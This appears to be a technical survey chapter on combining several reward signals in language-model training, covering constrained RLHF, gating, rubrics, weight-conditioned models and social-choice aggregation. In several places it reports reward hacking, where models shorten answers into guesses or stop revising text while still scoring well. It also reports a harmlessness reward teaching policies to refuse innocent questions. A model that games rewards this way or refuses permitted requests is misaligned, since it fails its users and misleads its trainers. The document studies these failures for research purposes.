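Priority helps most when the developer can check the most important signal directly. In a weighted sum, a gain on brevity can make up for a loss on correctness, and changing the weights only changes how large the gain must be. A developer who doesn't want this tradeoff can rank the signals instead, either by setting a minimum standard for one of them or by rewarding the others only when the main one succeeds.

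### Setting a minimum standard

In *Safe RLHF*, Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) aimed to make a chatbot as helpful as possible without making it harmful. Crowdworkers marked an answer as safe only if it posed no risk in any of 14 categories, and ranked pairs of answers separately for helpfulness and harmlessness. The workers agreed with each other more often on helpfulness (69 per cent of the time) and harmlessness (67 per cent) than on a single overall preference (62 per cent). The researchers then trained a reward model for helpfulness and a cost model for harm, with the cost model trained to score harmful answers above zero and harmless ones below.

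Ideally, no answer would have a positive cost. Reinforcement learning can't easily guarantee this, so Dai and colleagues limited the average cost instead. An average can hide bad cases, since nine answers with a cost of −1 and one with a cost of 9 average 0. A limit below zero leaves some margin, and in the later rounds of training the limit was −3.

Leaving out the KL penalty, training maximises

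(helpfulness − λ × cost) / (1 + λ)

The number λ is a Lagrange multiplier, which acts as a price on harm. The algorithm keeps adjusting it:

ln(new λ) = ln(λ) + α × λ × (average cost − limit)

In the third round, λ started at 1 and α was 0.04. Suppose the average cost is 2, which exceeds the limit of −3 by 5. Then ln(new λ) = 0 + 0.04 × 1 × 5 = 0.2, so λ rises to about 1.22. At λ = 1, a risky answer with a helpfulness of 5 and a cost of 3 is worth 1, the same as a cautious answer with a helpfulness of 1 and a cost of −1. After the update, the risky answer is worth 0.60 and the cautious one is still worth 1. If the average cost then drops to −5, which is 2 below the limit, λ falls to about 1.11.

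Over three rounds, the share of harmful answers on the evaluation prompts fell from 53 per cent to 2.5 per cent, and human evaluators also rated the final model as more helpful. The multiplier doesn't account for all of this improvement, because each round used new annotations and the later rounds added prompts from deliberate attacks on the model. A more direct test compared the method with seven fixed weights on the cost, from 0.01 to 100. The extreme weights improved one objective and worsened the other. Weights of 1 and 2 improved both, but less than the moving multiplier did, as judged by GPT-4.

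With a constraint, the developer still chooses a trade-off, but by setting a limit instead of a weight. *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* (2025) varied the limit on the average harm score and found that a looser limit made the model more helpful but less harmless. But a limit on harm is easier to explain than a weight of 1.22.

### The point where a signal stops being useful

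Constraints can also stop training from pushing a signal too far. In *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*, Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2023) trained GPT-2 to write the next line of everyday conversations. One reward measured how closely the line resembled a reference reply, and the other measured whether it had the same intent, such as asking a question. They defined "true" quality as the average of several other automatic measures of vocabulary and diversity. When they trained on either reward alone, quality rose to a peak, which they call the proxy point, and then fell.

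With two rewards, the turning points depend on each other. Moskovitz and colleagues fitted a surface to the quality scores from all these runs, and it peaked at a different pair of values from the two separate proxy points. Training towards the peak worked better than training towards the separate points, so a developer who tests each signal in isolation may set the wrong targets.

The simplest way to use a proxy point is as a cap above which a higher score adds no reward. This removes the incentive to overshoot but may not prevent overshooting. One version of the method kept the policy close to the starting model and required each reward to reach at least its proxy point. A reward's multiplier could fall to zero once the reward was high enough, yet the intent score kept rising past its target. A second version held each reward exactly at its proxy point, with multipliers that could become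 negative and push a reward back down, and did slightly better. A third version maximised both rewards under caps and did worse than the other two, probably because its training was less stable.

Both of the better versions beat fixed weights, which were tuned with as many runs as it took to find the proxy points. Targets 10 per cent too high or too low gave worse final results. Adjusting the targets during a single run saved a lot of computation, but the search was easier in this task because the range of workable targets was small.

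The method needs some access to the true objective, which developers usually lack, and the evidence for it comes from a small model and an automatic stand-in for quality. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) applied it to a learned reward model, using a gold model as the truth, but with only one reward, so it did not test how several proxy points interact. Moskovitz and colleagues also point out that standard methods guarantee convergence only for the average of all the policies during training, but developers release the last one. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026) proves convergence of the last policy for a modified algorithm.

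Capping a reward doesn't help much against the drift towards easy rewards. In the mathematics experiments of Li and colleagues, every answer under 200 tokens earned the same brevity reward, yet the models still cut their answers to nine tokens. Their Lagrangian run also ended in guessing, but it set a minimum on brevity, not correctness. It is therefore weak evidence against a minimum for correctness, which they did not test. Such a minimum would raise the weight on correctness as accuracy fell, but this might come too late if the model had already stopped producing correct answers.

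### Ranking the outcomes

Lexicographic order ranks outcomes as a dictionary ranks words. The most important signal decides, and the next one counts only in a tie. If training found the top-ranked policy, that policy would be Pareto-efficient on the signals, because any policy that dominated it would rank higher. The order is hard to use with reward models, whose scores are almost never exactly equal, so the less important signals would hardly ever count. Ties are common when signals are pass-or-fail, as in this comparison of four rules:

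| Rule | Correct, short | Correct, long | Wrong, short | Wrong, long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal sum | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Lexicographic | 1 | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0 |
| Minimum | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Gate | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |

For single responses with evenly spaced rewards, lexicographic order is the same as a weighted sum that puts twice as much weight on correctness as on brevity. A short wrong answer still gets a higher reward than a long wrong one, and GRPO magnifies that difference whenever a group contains no correct answer.

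The minimum rule gives no reward to wrong answers, but it also gives none to long correct answers, which a model may need to learn from first. Li and colleagues found that it also failed with their flawed reward for negative answers. Few of the problems have a negative answer, so the rule could rarely reward a correct one. With the rule, Qwen3-1.7B reached a pass@4 of 0.387, compared with 0.481 when trained on correctness alone, and Qwen3-4B collapsed to 0.051.

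The rule makes more sense when every requirement is compulsory and the model can already meet them all fairly often. The *KuaiRP Series Role-playing Models Technical Report* (2026) describes a reward for role-playing chat that is the minimum of three pass-or-fail checks, on format, length and novelty. None of these checks directly scores the quality of a reply, so the model has to learn quality from the rest of the training.

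A gate differs from the equal sum in one entry of the table, because it gives a short wrong answer no reward. Unlike lexicographic order, it therefore gives all wrong answers the same reward regardless of length, and few principals would object to that.

### How trust-anchored gating works

Li and colleagues call their version trust-anchored gating. The developer, or a test described below, picks one signal as the anchor, and the others earn credit only when the anchor does. The reward is

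R = anchor × (1 + λ1 r1 + λ2 r2 + ...) / (1 + λ1 + λ2 + ...)

where r1, r2 and so on are the auxiliary signals. Here each λ is a fixed number that sets the size of a bonus, unlike the Lagrange multiplier above. With one auxiliary signal and λ = 1, the formula gives the last row of the table.

In the three-action model from earlier, where a policy can guess, solve or do nothing useful, solving averaged 0.505 under the equal sum and guessing 0.55. Under the gate, solving still averages 0.505, but guessing falls to 0.10 because a guess earns reward only when it is right. Li and colleagues prove that GRPO then ends with the model always solving, from any starting policy and for any positive λ. The proof assumes that solving sometimes succeeds and that some guesses are wrong.

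A wrong answer always gets the lowest possible reward, so its GRPO advantage is never positive. If a group contains no correct answer, every reward is zero and the model learns nothing from that group, whereas training on an equally weighted sum of the signals would teach it to be brief.

The theorem covers average updates with two pass-or-fail signals, and it describes only the eventual result. A policy that started out solving 45 per cent of the time and guessing 5 per cent reached 99 per cent solving in 395 steps. In a harder case, where the two actions earn nearly the same reward, it took 1.2 million steps, far longer than any real training run.

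### What gating achieved

The table compares gating, using the brevity and speed rewards from the earlier experiments, with training on correctness alone. As before, a "fast" program is one that runs faster than the human reference solution.

| Task and model | Measure | Correctness only | Gating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, Qwen3-1.7B | Pass@4 | 0.481 | 0.453 |
| | Average tokens | 328 | 220 |
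| | Correct and short | 0.043 | 0.164 |
| Mathematics, Qwen3-4B | Pass@4 | 0.634 | 0.581 |
| | Average tokens | 310 | 175 |
| | Correct and short | 0.118 | 0.332 |
| Programming, Qwen3-1.7B | Pass@4 | 0.325 | 0.355 |
| | Average run time (ms) | 359 | 307 |
| | Correct and fast | 0.103 | 0.099 |
| Programming, Qwen3-4B | Pass@4 | 0.593 | 0.595 |
| | Average run time (ms) | 486 | 434 |
| | Correct and fast | 0.164 | 0.215 |

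In mathematics, gating shortened Qwen3-4B's answers by 44 per cent but lowered pass@4 by about five points, so the principal faces a trade-off. The single-attempt results given earlier show a slightly larger drop. In programming, Qwen3-4B kept its accuracy and wrote more programs that both worked and ran fast, so on these measures gating dominates training on correctness alone. But there were only 185 test problems, so differences of a point or two could be noise.

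Gating also almost eliminated the effect of the flawed reward for negative answers. Its pass@4 was 0.494 on the smaller model and 0.632 on the larger one, both close to the results of training on correctness alone. When Li and colleagues combined correctness, brevity and the flawed reward, gating kept 82 and 90 per cent of the accuracy of the correctness-only runs. Summing the three rewards equally gave an accuracy below 0.02.

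A gate is also easier to tune than a weight. With gating, Qwen3-1.7B's accuracy stayed between 0.254 and 0.282 as λ went from 0.25 to 4, compared with 0.310 for correctness alone. But 39 per cent of its answers were short and wrong, up from 7 per cent with correctness alone, even though the gate gives such answers no reward. The model had probably learned to write less in general, even on problems that needed more work. It would have got many of those problems wrong anyway, since accuracy fell by only about three points.

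The habit reduced accuracy more on the two Llama models, where gating gave accuracies of 0.657 and 0.627, against 0.766 with correctness alone. Li and colleagues acknowledge that every method that shortened the Llama models' answers also made them less accurate. On a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, gating gave an accuracy of 0.663, compared with 0.579 for the equal sum and 0.708 for correctness alone.

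### Which signal should be the anchor?

In these experiments, it was easy to guess that correctness should be the anchor. Li and colleagues also tested a way of choosing the anchor without that knowledge. They trained a separate copy of the starting model on each signal alone for 300 steps and measured how far each copy had moved. The signal that moved its copy least became the anchor, and the copies were not used again. The idea is that an easily exploited signal moves a model further because it pushes the model into behaviour it almost never showed before.

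They measured movement with reverse KL per token, which averages over the trained copy's responses, as the KL penalty does. If the starting model gives a canned answer once in a million times and the trained copy gives it half the time, the reverse KL for the whole response is about 6.2. If the starting model gives the canned answer once in a thousand times, it is about 2.8. Forward KL instead averages over the starting model's responses, which almost never include the canned answer, so it is about 0.69 in both cases and doesn't reflect how strange the new behaviour is.

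The test picked correctness in every setting. The auxiliary signal moved the model 2.8 to 23 times as far as correctness did in mathematics, and 12 to 21 times as far in programming. With forward KL, the test would have picked brevity for Qwen3-4B.

Li and colleagues accept that a small movement does not prove that a signal matches the true aim, since the model may already show the behaviour the signal rewards. In their three-action model, the reverse KL of a fully trained copy equals −ln(p), where p is how often the starting model showed the behaviour that the copy ends up with. Suppose a chatbot flatters users 30 per cent of the time and corrects their mistakes 5 per cent of the time. A signal that rewards flattery moves it by 1.2 and one that rewards correction by 3.0, so the test would make the flattery signal the anchor.

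A signal that the model already satisfies causes a different problem. If every response passes a format check, training on that check doesn't change the model, and the check becomes the anchor, so the gate is always open. With correctness and brevity as the auxiliary signals and each λ equal to 1, the reward becomes (1 + correctness + brevity)/3, which GRPO treats the same as the equal sum.

Gating also assumes that at least one signal is trustworthy. In the earlier example, response Z scored highest on both signals although X was better on both of the principal's aims. With λ = 1, Z gets a higher reward than X whichever signal is the anchor (0.76 against 0.42 with Signal 1, and 0.81 against 0.32 with Signal 2). Li and colleagues leave open what to do when several signals are equally important, or when none deserves priority.

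### When nothing can be checked

Open-ended conversation has no known final answer to check against, so any priority has to rest on someone's judgment. Safe RLHF used a cost model for this. The version used in the third round correctly classified about 86 per cent of test answers as safe or harmful, so the standard behind the priority was wrong about one time in seven.

Recent work relies more on rubrics, which are lists of criteria that a judge model or a program marks one by one. Some rubrics make certain items mandatory. *KWBench* (2026), a test of professional knowledge work, gives a response zero if it fails any mandatory item, and otherwise scores it as

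0.40 + 0.35 × share of good-to-have items + 0.25 × share of ideal items

A financial model with the wrong discount rate scores zero even if the report is well written. *Bank-World* (2026), which tests AI agents on banking tasks, uses a similar rule for some items, which fail if a software check fails. These checks matter most for judging whether the agent took the required actions, because software can confirm that even when nobody can write a formula for a good conversation.

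Both of these are benchmarks, but Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards*, used such a gate in training, on questions about images. Their rubrics separate essential criteria from additional ones. Where possible, a language model extracts a value from the response without seeing the right answer, and a program checks it. Otherwise, a judge model scores the criterion 0, 0.5 or 1. The reward is a weighted sum of these scores, but it drops to zero if the response fails any essential criterion or only partly meets two of them.

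If every response in a group fails an essential criterion, the rescaling methods of the previous section could give the least bad one full marks and let it through the gate. Yu and colleagues limit it to half marks in that case, but under their rule, a response with half marks on one essential criterion still passes if it fully meets the others.

On three sets of training data, the method raised the average score over 15 benchmarks by 0.8 to 1.7 points, compared with training only on checkable answers. The gain is small, and this comparison doesn't isolate how much of it came from the gate. Many of the tasks had a final answer that a program could check, unlike most conversations.

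*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) describes a way to build the gate into the judge's instructions. If a rubric subtracts a point for a harmful suggestion, a model can earn the point back by adding more content. The method therefore groups criteria into broader dimensions and ends each one with a clause naming a failure, such as delaying urgent care. If the clause applies, the response gets no credit for that dimension. But the reward is still the sum of the dimension scores, so a response that fails one dimension can make up for it on the others.

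A rubric can also filter responses without being part of the reward. *Direct Reasoning Optimization* (2025) rejects whole groups of responses that score too low on the rubric and trains on the rest with a separate reward. Without this filter, a model that was supposed to revise text sometimes stopped changing it and still received a high reward. Filtering worked better than adding the rubric scores to the reward. The share of rejected groups also fell during training on two of the tasks, so the model was learning to meet the rubric without being directly rewarded for it. The filter helped little on a task whose answers had a rigid data format, which made thorough rubric checks difficult to write.

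Rubrics leave out whatever their writers didn't think of. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey, cites a proof that, for any fixed list of criteria, some possible true reward is uncorrelated with the rubric's scores. This is a worst case, and a list written by people who know the task should do much better. According to the survey, rubrics also become less informative among very good responses, because most of them meet every criterion.

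Adding mandatory items covers more failures but makes training less efficient. Suppose that a model meets each item 60 per cent of the time, independently of the others. With five mandatory items, about 8 per cent of responses pass them all, and 52 per cent of groups of eight responses contain none that pass. With ten items, 95 per cent of groups contain none. Every reward in those groups is zero, so the model learns nothing from them under GRPO. A developer should therefore make items mandatory only for a few failures that no other quality could excuse.

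## Who chooses the trade-off, and can it be chosen after training?

When a developer sets weights, limits or gates before training, everyone who later uses the model gets the same balance between the aims. A user who wants shorter or more cautious answers needs another training run. In *Rewarded soups*, Rame, Couairon and colleagues (2023) object that this leaves the decision to engineers and makes it less transparent. They prefer to train for many balances and let the user choose afterwards.

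The direct way to let someone choose the trade-off after training is to train a separate model for each weighting of the signals. In a 2026 test with two signals, eleven weightings took 102 hours on one graphics processor. The number of weightings also grows quickly with the number of signals, so researchers have looked for methods that need less computing.

### Averaging trained models

Rame and colleagues' method, the rewarded soup, has three steps:

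1. Train one copy of the same starting model on each reward signal alone.
2. Average the parameters of the copies, giving each copy a share.
3. Try several sets of shares on validation prompts and keep the one that best suits the user.

With two signals, this method takes two training runs, and the balance can then be changed without further training. But neural networks are non-linear, so averaging the copies' parameters does not necessarily average their behaviour. Rame and colleagues rely on two hypotheses. The first is that an averaged model scores at least as well on every reward as the same weighted average of the copies' scores. The second is that the averaged models together cover the Pareto front. They prove that both hold approximately under simplifying assumptions, which are plausible when the copies stay close to their shared starting point. The first hypothesis fails for models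 trained from scratch.

With a 7-billion-parameter model that summarised text, a soup made from two training runs did about as well as a series of runs with different reward weights. The score was the area between the front and an ideal point, so lower is better. On news articles, the soup scored 0.367 and the series 0.340. On Reddit posts, the soup scored 1.176 and the series 1.186. Rame and colleagues note that nobody knows the true front in such tasks, so this comparison only shows that the soup matches what the same training procedure can reach.

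In theory, the copies can be combined exactly. Xiong and Singh (2025) explain in *Projection Optimization* that if every copy is optimal under the same KL penalty, the best policy for a weighted sum of the rewards gives each response a probability proportional to the product of the copies' probabilities, each raised to the power of that copy's weight.

Suppose a model can give a detailed answer that scores (1, 0) on helpfulness and harmlessness, a refusal that scores (0, 1) or a careful answer that scores (0.8, 0.8). The starting model gives each equally often, and β = 0.1. The copy trained on helpfulness then gives the careful answer 12 per cent of the time and the detailed one 88 per cent. The copy trained on harmlessness gives the careful answer 12 per cent of the time and refuses 88 per cent. Switching between the copies at random would still give the careful answer 12 per cent of the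 time. Taking the geometric mean of the two copies' probabilities for each answer, then rescaling the results to sum to 1, raises this to 91 per cent. This happens because the careful answer is the only one to which both copies give a substantial probability.

This method runs every copy for each token it generates. A soup runs a single model but lacks the guarantee, and it has done less well in later tests. *SURF* tested a soup on Reddit summaries with a half-billion-parameter model and reported a hypervolume of 0.75, against 3.76 for separate runs at evenly spaced weights.

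### Cheaper separate runs

Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond One-Preference-Fits-All Alignment*, kept one model per weighting but reduced the computation each run needed. Their method, MODPO, extends direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a policy on human comparisons without reinforcement learning. DPO solves the KL-penalty formula for the reward. In a fully trained policy, a response's reward equals β times the logarithm of the ratio of its new probability to its starting probability, plus a constant for each prompt. Training can therefore use β times that logarithm as the score in the Bradley–Terry formula, and adjust the policy until the formula fits the annotators' choices.

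MODPO does this for a weighted sum. Suppose the comparisons are about helpfulness, and a separate reward model scores harmlessness. For any two responses A and B, a fully trained policy satisfies

β × (change in the log-odds of A over B) = w1 × (helpfulness gap) + w2 × (harmlessness gap)

MODPO solves this for the helpfulness gap and fits the result to the comparisons:

helpfulness gap = (β × change in log-odds − w2 × harmlessness gap) / w1

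If annotators find A more helpful than B 88 per cent of the time, the helpfulness gap is 2. If A also scores 2 points lower on harmlessness, equal weights make the gaps cancel, and training leaves the odds of A over B unchanged. With weights of 0.8 on helpfulness and 0.2 on harmlessness, the right-hand side of the first equation is 1.2, so with β = 1 the odds rise about 3.3 times.

Zhou and colleagues prove that their method has the same optimum as reinforcement learning on the weighted sum. The method matched or beat that approach on safety and on answering long questions, with about a third of the computation. The harmlessness model needs training only once, but each weighting still needs its own policy. The user can therefore choose only from the weightings for which the developer has trained a policy.

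### Telling the model the weights

A single model can cover the whole range if it takes the weights as an input. *HyperDPO* (Ren, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) draws a random set of weights at each training step and feeds it to the model along with the prompt. The user then sets the weights when using the model, and can also change how far the model moves from its starting point. Doubling β, the strength of the penalty on that movement, for example, only requires averaging the log-probabilities (up to a constant) that the starting and trained models give each response.

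*Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026) lists several other ways to supply the user's preference, including Rewards-in-Context (RiC), which puts reward information into the prompt, and Panacea, which builds the preference weights into small trainable layers added to the network.

All of these methods require choosing which weightings to train on. *Which Preferences to Train On?* (Lee, Cho and Park, 2026) shows that a good choice for one pair of signals can be a bad one for another. Training mostly on balanced weightings was the best of three fixed choices for harmlessness and helpfulness, but the worst for humour and helpfulness.

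Maximising the average score over weightings can also disadvantage the users whose weightings are hardest to serve. Suppose 10 per cent of weightings are hard. One policy scores 1.2 on the easy weightings and 0.3 on the hard ones, which averages 1.11. Another scores 1.0 and 0.5, which averages 0.95. Training on the average favours the first policy, although it does worse on the hard weightings.

Lee and colleagues' method, MAESTRO, therefore changes the distribution of training weightings as training proceeds. After each batch, an adversary shifts the distribution towards the weightings on which the current policy performs worst, and the policy then trains on weightings drawn from it. The weights appear as ordinary text before the prompt, such as "Be 80% harmless, 20% helpful." Asked which animals one can hunt for fun, the trained model listed some when all the weight was on helpfulness,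 added advice about licences and local laws at equal weights, and refused when all the weight was on harmlessness.

The table shows averages over five runs on mostly harmful prompts, with helpfulness and harmlessness as the two signals. All methods started from the same 7-billion-parameter model. Bone Soups is a variant of the rewarded soup that trains its copies on uneven mixtures of the signals.

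| Method | Hypervolume | Average score at the requested weights | Score at the worst-served weights | GPU hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rewarded soup | 8.79 | 0.98 | 0.29 | 18.5 |
| Bone Soups | 9.48 | 1.12 | 0.41 | at least 18.8 |
| RiC | 6.60 | 0.83 | 0.02 | 20.1 |
| Panacea | 7.72 | 0.77 | 0.32 | 20.4 |
| MAESTRO | 10.59 | 1.32 | 0.76 | 9.0 |

MAESTRO's lead here is much larger than the variation between runs, but it nearly disappeared on Reddit summaries. There, MAESTRO's hypervolume was 1.478 against 1.470 for Bone Soups, and two other methods had higher average scores at the requested weights. Lee and colleagues found that the two reward models for that task rated responses almost independently, which left little trade-off to control.

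### Why equal steps in the weights give unequal steps in behaviour

Take the earlier model that starts out giving thorough and terse answers equally often, with accuracy and brevity as the signals and β = 0.1. Five evenly spaced weights give the following results:

| Weight on accuracy | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of thorough answers | under 0.1% | 0.7% | 50% | 99.3% | over 99.9% |

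The five settings produce three distinct behaviours. To get thorough answers 25 or 75 per cent of the time, the user would need weights of about 0.445 or 0.555, respectively.

*SURF* explains this by how fast the outcome moves along the front as the weight changes. For a single prompt with two signals and a KL penalty, the speed at weight w is

(1/β) × √(w² + (1 − w)²) × variance of (r1 − r2)

where the variance is over the responses that the policy for that weight gives. In the example it is 1 at a weight of 0.5 and about 0.03 at 0.25, because a policy that nearly always gives the same answer has almost no variance left.

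For real models nobody knows the speed in advance, so the method estimates it. It trains briefly at evenly spaced weights and uses the distances between neighbouring outcomes to estimate what share of the front lies below each weight. It then picks new weights that divide the front into equal shares and continues training from the models it already has.

On Reddit summaries, the largest gap between neighbouring outcomes was 2.9 times the smallest with this method, against 5.9 times with evenly spaced weights and the same training budget. Hypervolume rose from 3.76 to 4.03, which is within the variation between test batches. Most of the benefit is therefore more even control over the trade-off, with little change to the Pareto front.

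### What the user's dial cannot reach

All these methods let the user move along a front defined by the developer's reward signals. The methods can fix a wrong trade-off, but they can't produce an outcome that the signals score too low. In the earlier example of X, Y and Z, both copies in a rewarded soup would learn to give Z, and so would a model conditioned on any weights, so no setting would give the user X, the better response.

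Lee and colleagues found a milder case in a real reward model. On HH-RLHF, a collection of ordinary and harmful requests, the harmlessness signal rewarded refusals even of innocent questions, such as one about the health benefits of yogurt. The policies learned to refuse such questions when users asked for a lot of harmlessness. Lee and colleagues then rescored the same answers with reward models they had kept out of training. In the harmlessness-heavy half of every method's front, turning up harmlessness lowered both the helpfulness and harmlessness scores, so users got a dominated outcome, although the training signals showed an ordinary trade-off.

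Letting users set the weights after training also excludes other affected people from the decision. A user who sets the weight on harmlessness to zero may be making that choice for the people a dangerous answer would hurt. So even with perfect reward signals, the trade-off may have to balance the interests of several people.

### Several principals with the same beliefs

If each signal measures what a different person wants, a weighted sum of signals is a weighted sum of people's interests. The best-known argument for combining them this way is the economist John Harsanyi's aggregation theorem. *Servant of Many Masters* (Critch and Russell, 2017) states it for an agent acting for several principals. If the principals agree about how likely each policy is to lead to each outcome, a Pareto-efficient policy maximises a fixed weighted sum of their utilities. As with several aims of one principal,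 this holds because the set of attainable averages is convex, and only positive weights guarantee that a maximising policy is efficient.

The theorem doesn't determine what the weights should be. It also assumes that the principals have the same beliefs, but people who disagree about what an AI system should do often disagree about the facts too. Two groups of annotators may both want safe medical advice and still rate an answer differently because only one group thinks the treatment works.

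### Betting on who is right

Critch and Russell show what changes when beliefs differ. Alice and Bob own a robot that will divide a cake for them. Each values no cake at 0, half a cake at 20 and a whole cake at 30. Neither cares about the cake's colour, but Alice is 90 per cent sure it will be red, and Bob is 90 per cent sure it will be green.

If the robot always splits the cake, Alice and Bob each get 20. If the robot instead gives the whole cake to Alice when the cake is red and to Bob when it is green, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27, so both prefer this policy before they see the cake.

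A robot that maximises a fixed weighted sum after seeing the cake cannot do this. If the weight on Alice is between 1/3 and 2/3, the robot always splits the cake, because splitting scores 20 and giving one person the whole cake scores 30 times that person's weight, which is less than 20. If the weight on Alice is below 1/3, it always gives the whole cake to Bob, and if the weight is above 2/3, it always gives the whole cake to Alice. At exactly 1/3 or 2/3, it is indifferent between splitting the cake and giving it all to one person, but one of the two people still expects at most 20.

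Critch and Russell prove that an efficient agent must do two things. It must use each principal's own beliefs to estimate how well an action serves that principal, and it must shift its priorities as it observes the world. After a series of observations, the priority of a principal is

starting weight × probability that the principal's beliefs gave to those observations

taking the agent's own past actions as given. If Alice and Bob start with equal weights and the cake is red, Alice's priority is 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 and Bob's is 0.05, so the robot gives Alice the cake. Small differences in foresight add up over time. If Alice's beliefs gave each of ten observations a probability of 0.6 and Bob's gave each 0.5, Alice would end up with about six times Bob's priority. When the principals have the same beliefs, the probabilities are always equal, the priorities stay fixed, and the theorem reduces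 to Harsanyi's.

The result is about efficiency judged by each principal's own expectations, which may not match how things turn out. If q is the true probability of a red cake, the bet gives Alice 30q on average and Bob 30(1 − q). Whenever q is between 1/3 and 2/3, both averages are below 20, so the split dominates the bet. Alice and Bob accept the bet only because at least one of them is badly wrong. An outsider who knew the chance was even would advise them against it.

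The theorem also assumes that the principals know each other's beliefs and still disagree. Bob has a reason to back out once the cake turns out to be red, and Critch and Russell accept that such agreements work only if the principals still honour them after the bets are settled. They hope this kind of sharing could make joint ownership of powerful AI systems attractive to countries that would otherwise race to build their own.

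### The average or the worst-off

Even when people agree on the facts, someone has to decide how much inequality between them to accept. Xiong and Singh use a family of rules known as the weighted p-norm, where person i has a score ri and a weight αi, the weights add up to 1, and p is at most 1:

combined score = (α1 r1^p + α2 r2^p + ... + αm rm^p)^(1/p)

With p = 1 this is the weighted average. As p falls, low scores count for more. In the limit, it becomes the geometric mean at p = 0 and the lowest score at p = −∞. Maximising the lowest score, which means doing the best for whoever does worst, is called maximin.

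Suppose a developer has to pick one of three policies for three people with equal weights, and that each person rates the policies out of ten:

| Policy | Ann | Ben | Cara | p = 1 (average) | p = 0 | p = −1 | p = −∞ (maximin) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 9 | 1 | **6.67** | 4.48 | 2.48 | 1 |
| B | 7 | 6 | 4 | 5.67 | **5.52** | **5.36** | 4 |
| C | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5.00 | 5.00 | 5.00 | **5** |

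The average selects A, which is almost useless to Cara. Maximin selects C, which gives Ann and Ben nine fewer points in total than A and gives Cara four more. The rules in between select B until p falls to about −3.4. None of the three policies dominates another, so the rules differ only in the trade-off they make.

A weighted average can also select C, if Cara gets more than 60 per cent of the weight and Ann and Ben share the rest equally. With maximin, nobody has to work out in advance that Cara needs so much weight.

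Xiong and Singh note that p-norms lead to Pareto-efficient outcomes when all the rewards are positive. Maximin is an exception because, like Tchebycheff scalarization, it can give an outcome the same score as one that dominates it.

These rules also depend on where each scale starts, and human comparisons don't settle that for a learned reward model. If everyone's scores in the table rose by ten, the geometric mean would be 16.1 for A and 15.6 for B, so a developer using it would now choose A. The developer would still choose A using the average and C using maximin. But if only Cara's scores rose by ten, the developer would choose A under maximin too, because Cara would no longer be the worst-off. Xiong and Singh deal with this by assuming a known baseline policy that earns the same average reward on every objective, though someone still has to choose that baseline.

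To avoid retraining the model for each p, the developer can set a target for the combined score and repeatedly move the policy towards it. Suppose the target is that nobody scores below 5, and the current policy is A. The nearest scores that meet the target are (10, 9, 5), so only Cara falls short, and the next step maximises her score alone. If two people fell short, the next step would weight their scores by the size of their shortfalls. Each step maximises an ordinary weighted sum, which the developer can do by combining policies already trained on single objectives. The method also handles groups that share objectives but weigh them differently, either by trying to meet every group's target or by minimising a combined measure of how far each group falls short.

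The developer still has to choose p, the weights, and whose scores to include. *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (LaCroix, 2026) argues that such choices are a matter of governance as well as engineering. A system can pursue its stated objective perfectly, under full supervision, and still serve one group at the expense of another. In predictive policing, for example, the communities that the system affects most have the least opportunity to correct it. LaCroix wants institutions through which affected people can contest how developers set objectives and evaluate systems. This argument is a good reason to ask Cara before choosing A, but it doesn't determine which p to use after Ann, Ben and Cara have all been consulted.

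### Letting the signals bid for influence

*Common-agency Games for Multi-Objective Test-Time Alignment* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) presents CAGE, a method based on an economic model in which several parties pay the same agent to act in their interests. The agent is a language model whose parameters stay fixed, and CAGE treats each signal as one of the paying parties. The user gives each signal a weight, but CAGE does not start by adding the signals up.

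For each new token, the method takes the 50 most likely candidates. Each signal values a candidate at its score times the user's weight, and offers a bid for it between zero and that value. The model adds up the bids and gives each candidate a probability proportional to

starting probability × e^(total bid / τ)

where τ plays the same role as β in the KL penalty. A signal's payoff is the average of its value minus its bid, over the candidates that the model might pick. Bidding the full value would leave no payoff, so a signal bids less, as people do in a sealed-bid auction where the winner pays their own bid. The method repeatedly recalculates each signal's best bid, given the others' bids, until the bids stop changing.

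Chen and colleagues prove that the game has a unique equilibrium policy, so the starting bids don't affect which equilibrium the game has. According to another of their theorems, that policy maximises

user's weighted score − J × τ × KL(policy, starting policy) − J × c

where J is the number of signals and c is the largest value, over all the candidates, of τ × ln(starting probability / new probability). The second penalty discourages the policy from making any candidate much less likely than it was before. So the equilibrium is optimal for an adjusted version of what the user wants, and the adjustment grows with the number of signals.

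A small example shows how much this can matter. Suppose two candidate tokens start out equally likely, every signal scores the first token 1 and the second 0, the user's weights are equal and add up to 1, and τ = 0.1, as in the paper's experiments. An ordinary weighted sum with the same τ would pick the first token more than 99.9 per cent of the time, however many signals there were. Solving the bidding game gives:

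| Number of signals | Chance of the better token |
|---|---|
| 1 | 88% |
| 2 | 77% |
| 5 | 50% |

All the signals agree, yet with five of them the model behaves as if it had none. Each signal gains when the others bid for the first token, but it has to pay for its own bid. With five signals, each values the token at only 0.2, and even a small bid costs at least as much as it brings in, so none of them bids. (For two signals, the theorem's formula gives 75 per cent instead of 77. It counts the KL penalty once for every signal, whereas in this game the penalty applies only once. The second penalty grows with the number of signals either way.)

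The equilibrium is stable because no signal can gain by changing only its own bid. It is still inefficient as measured by the signals, because always picking the first token would raise every score. The developer can reduce this loss by lowering τ. With five signals and τ = 0.01, the model picks the first token about 95 per cent of the time. But if the signals ranked the tokens wrongly, staying near the starting model would protect the user, as a KL penalty sometimes does.

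In experiments, the model always picked the most likely token, so underbidding affected the text only when it made a worse token the most likely. On safety prompts with two signals and a 7-billion-parameter model, CAGE had a hypervolume of 261, against 114 for the best of three earlier methods. With three signals, on a different task with a different base model, it scored 7.26, against 7.17 for the only method Chen and colleagues compared it with. The smaller lead is consistent with a penalty that grows with the number of signals, but the change of task could equally explain it.

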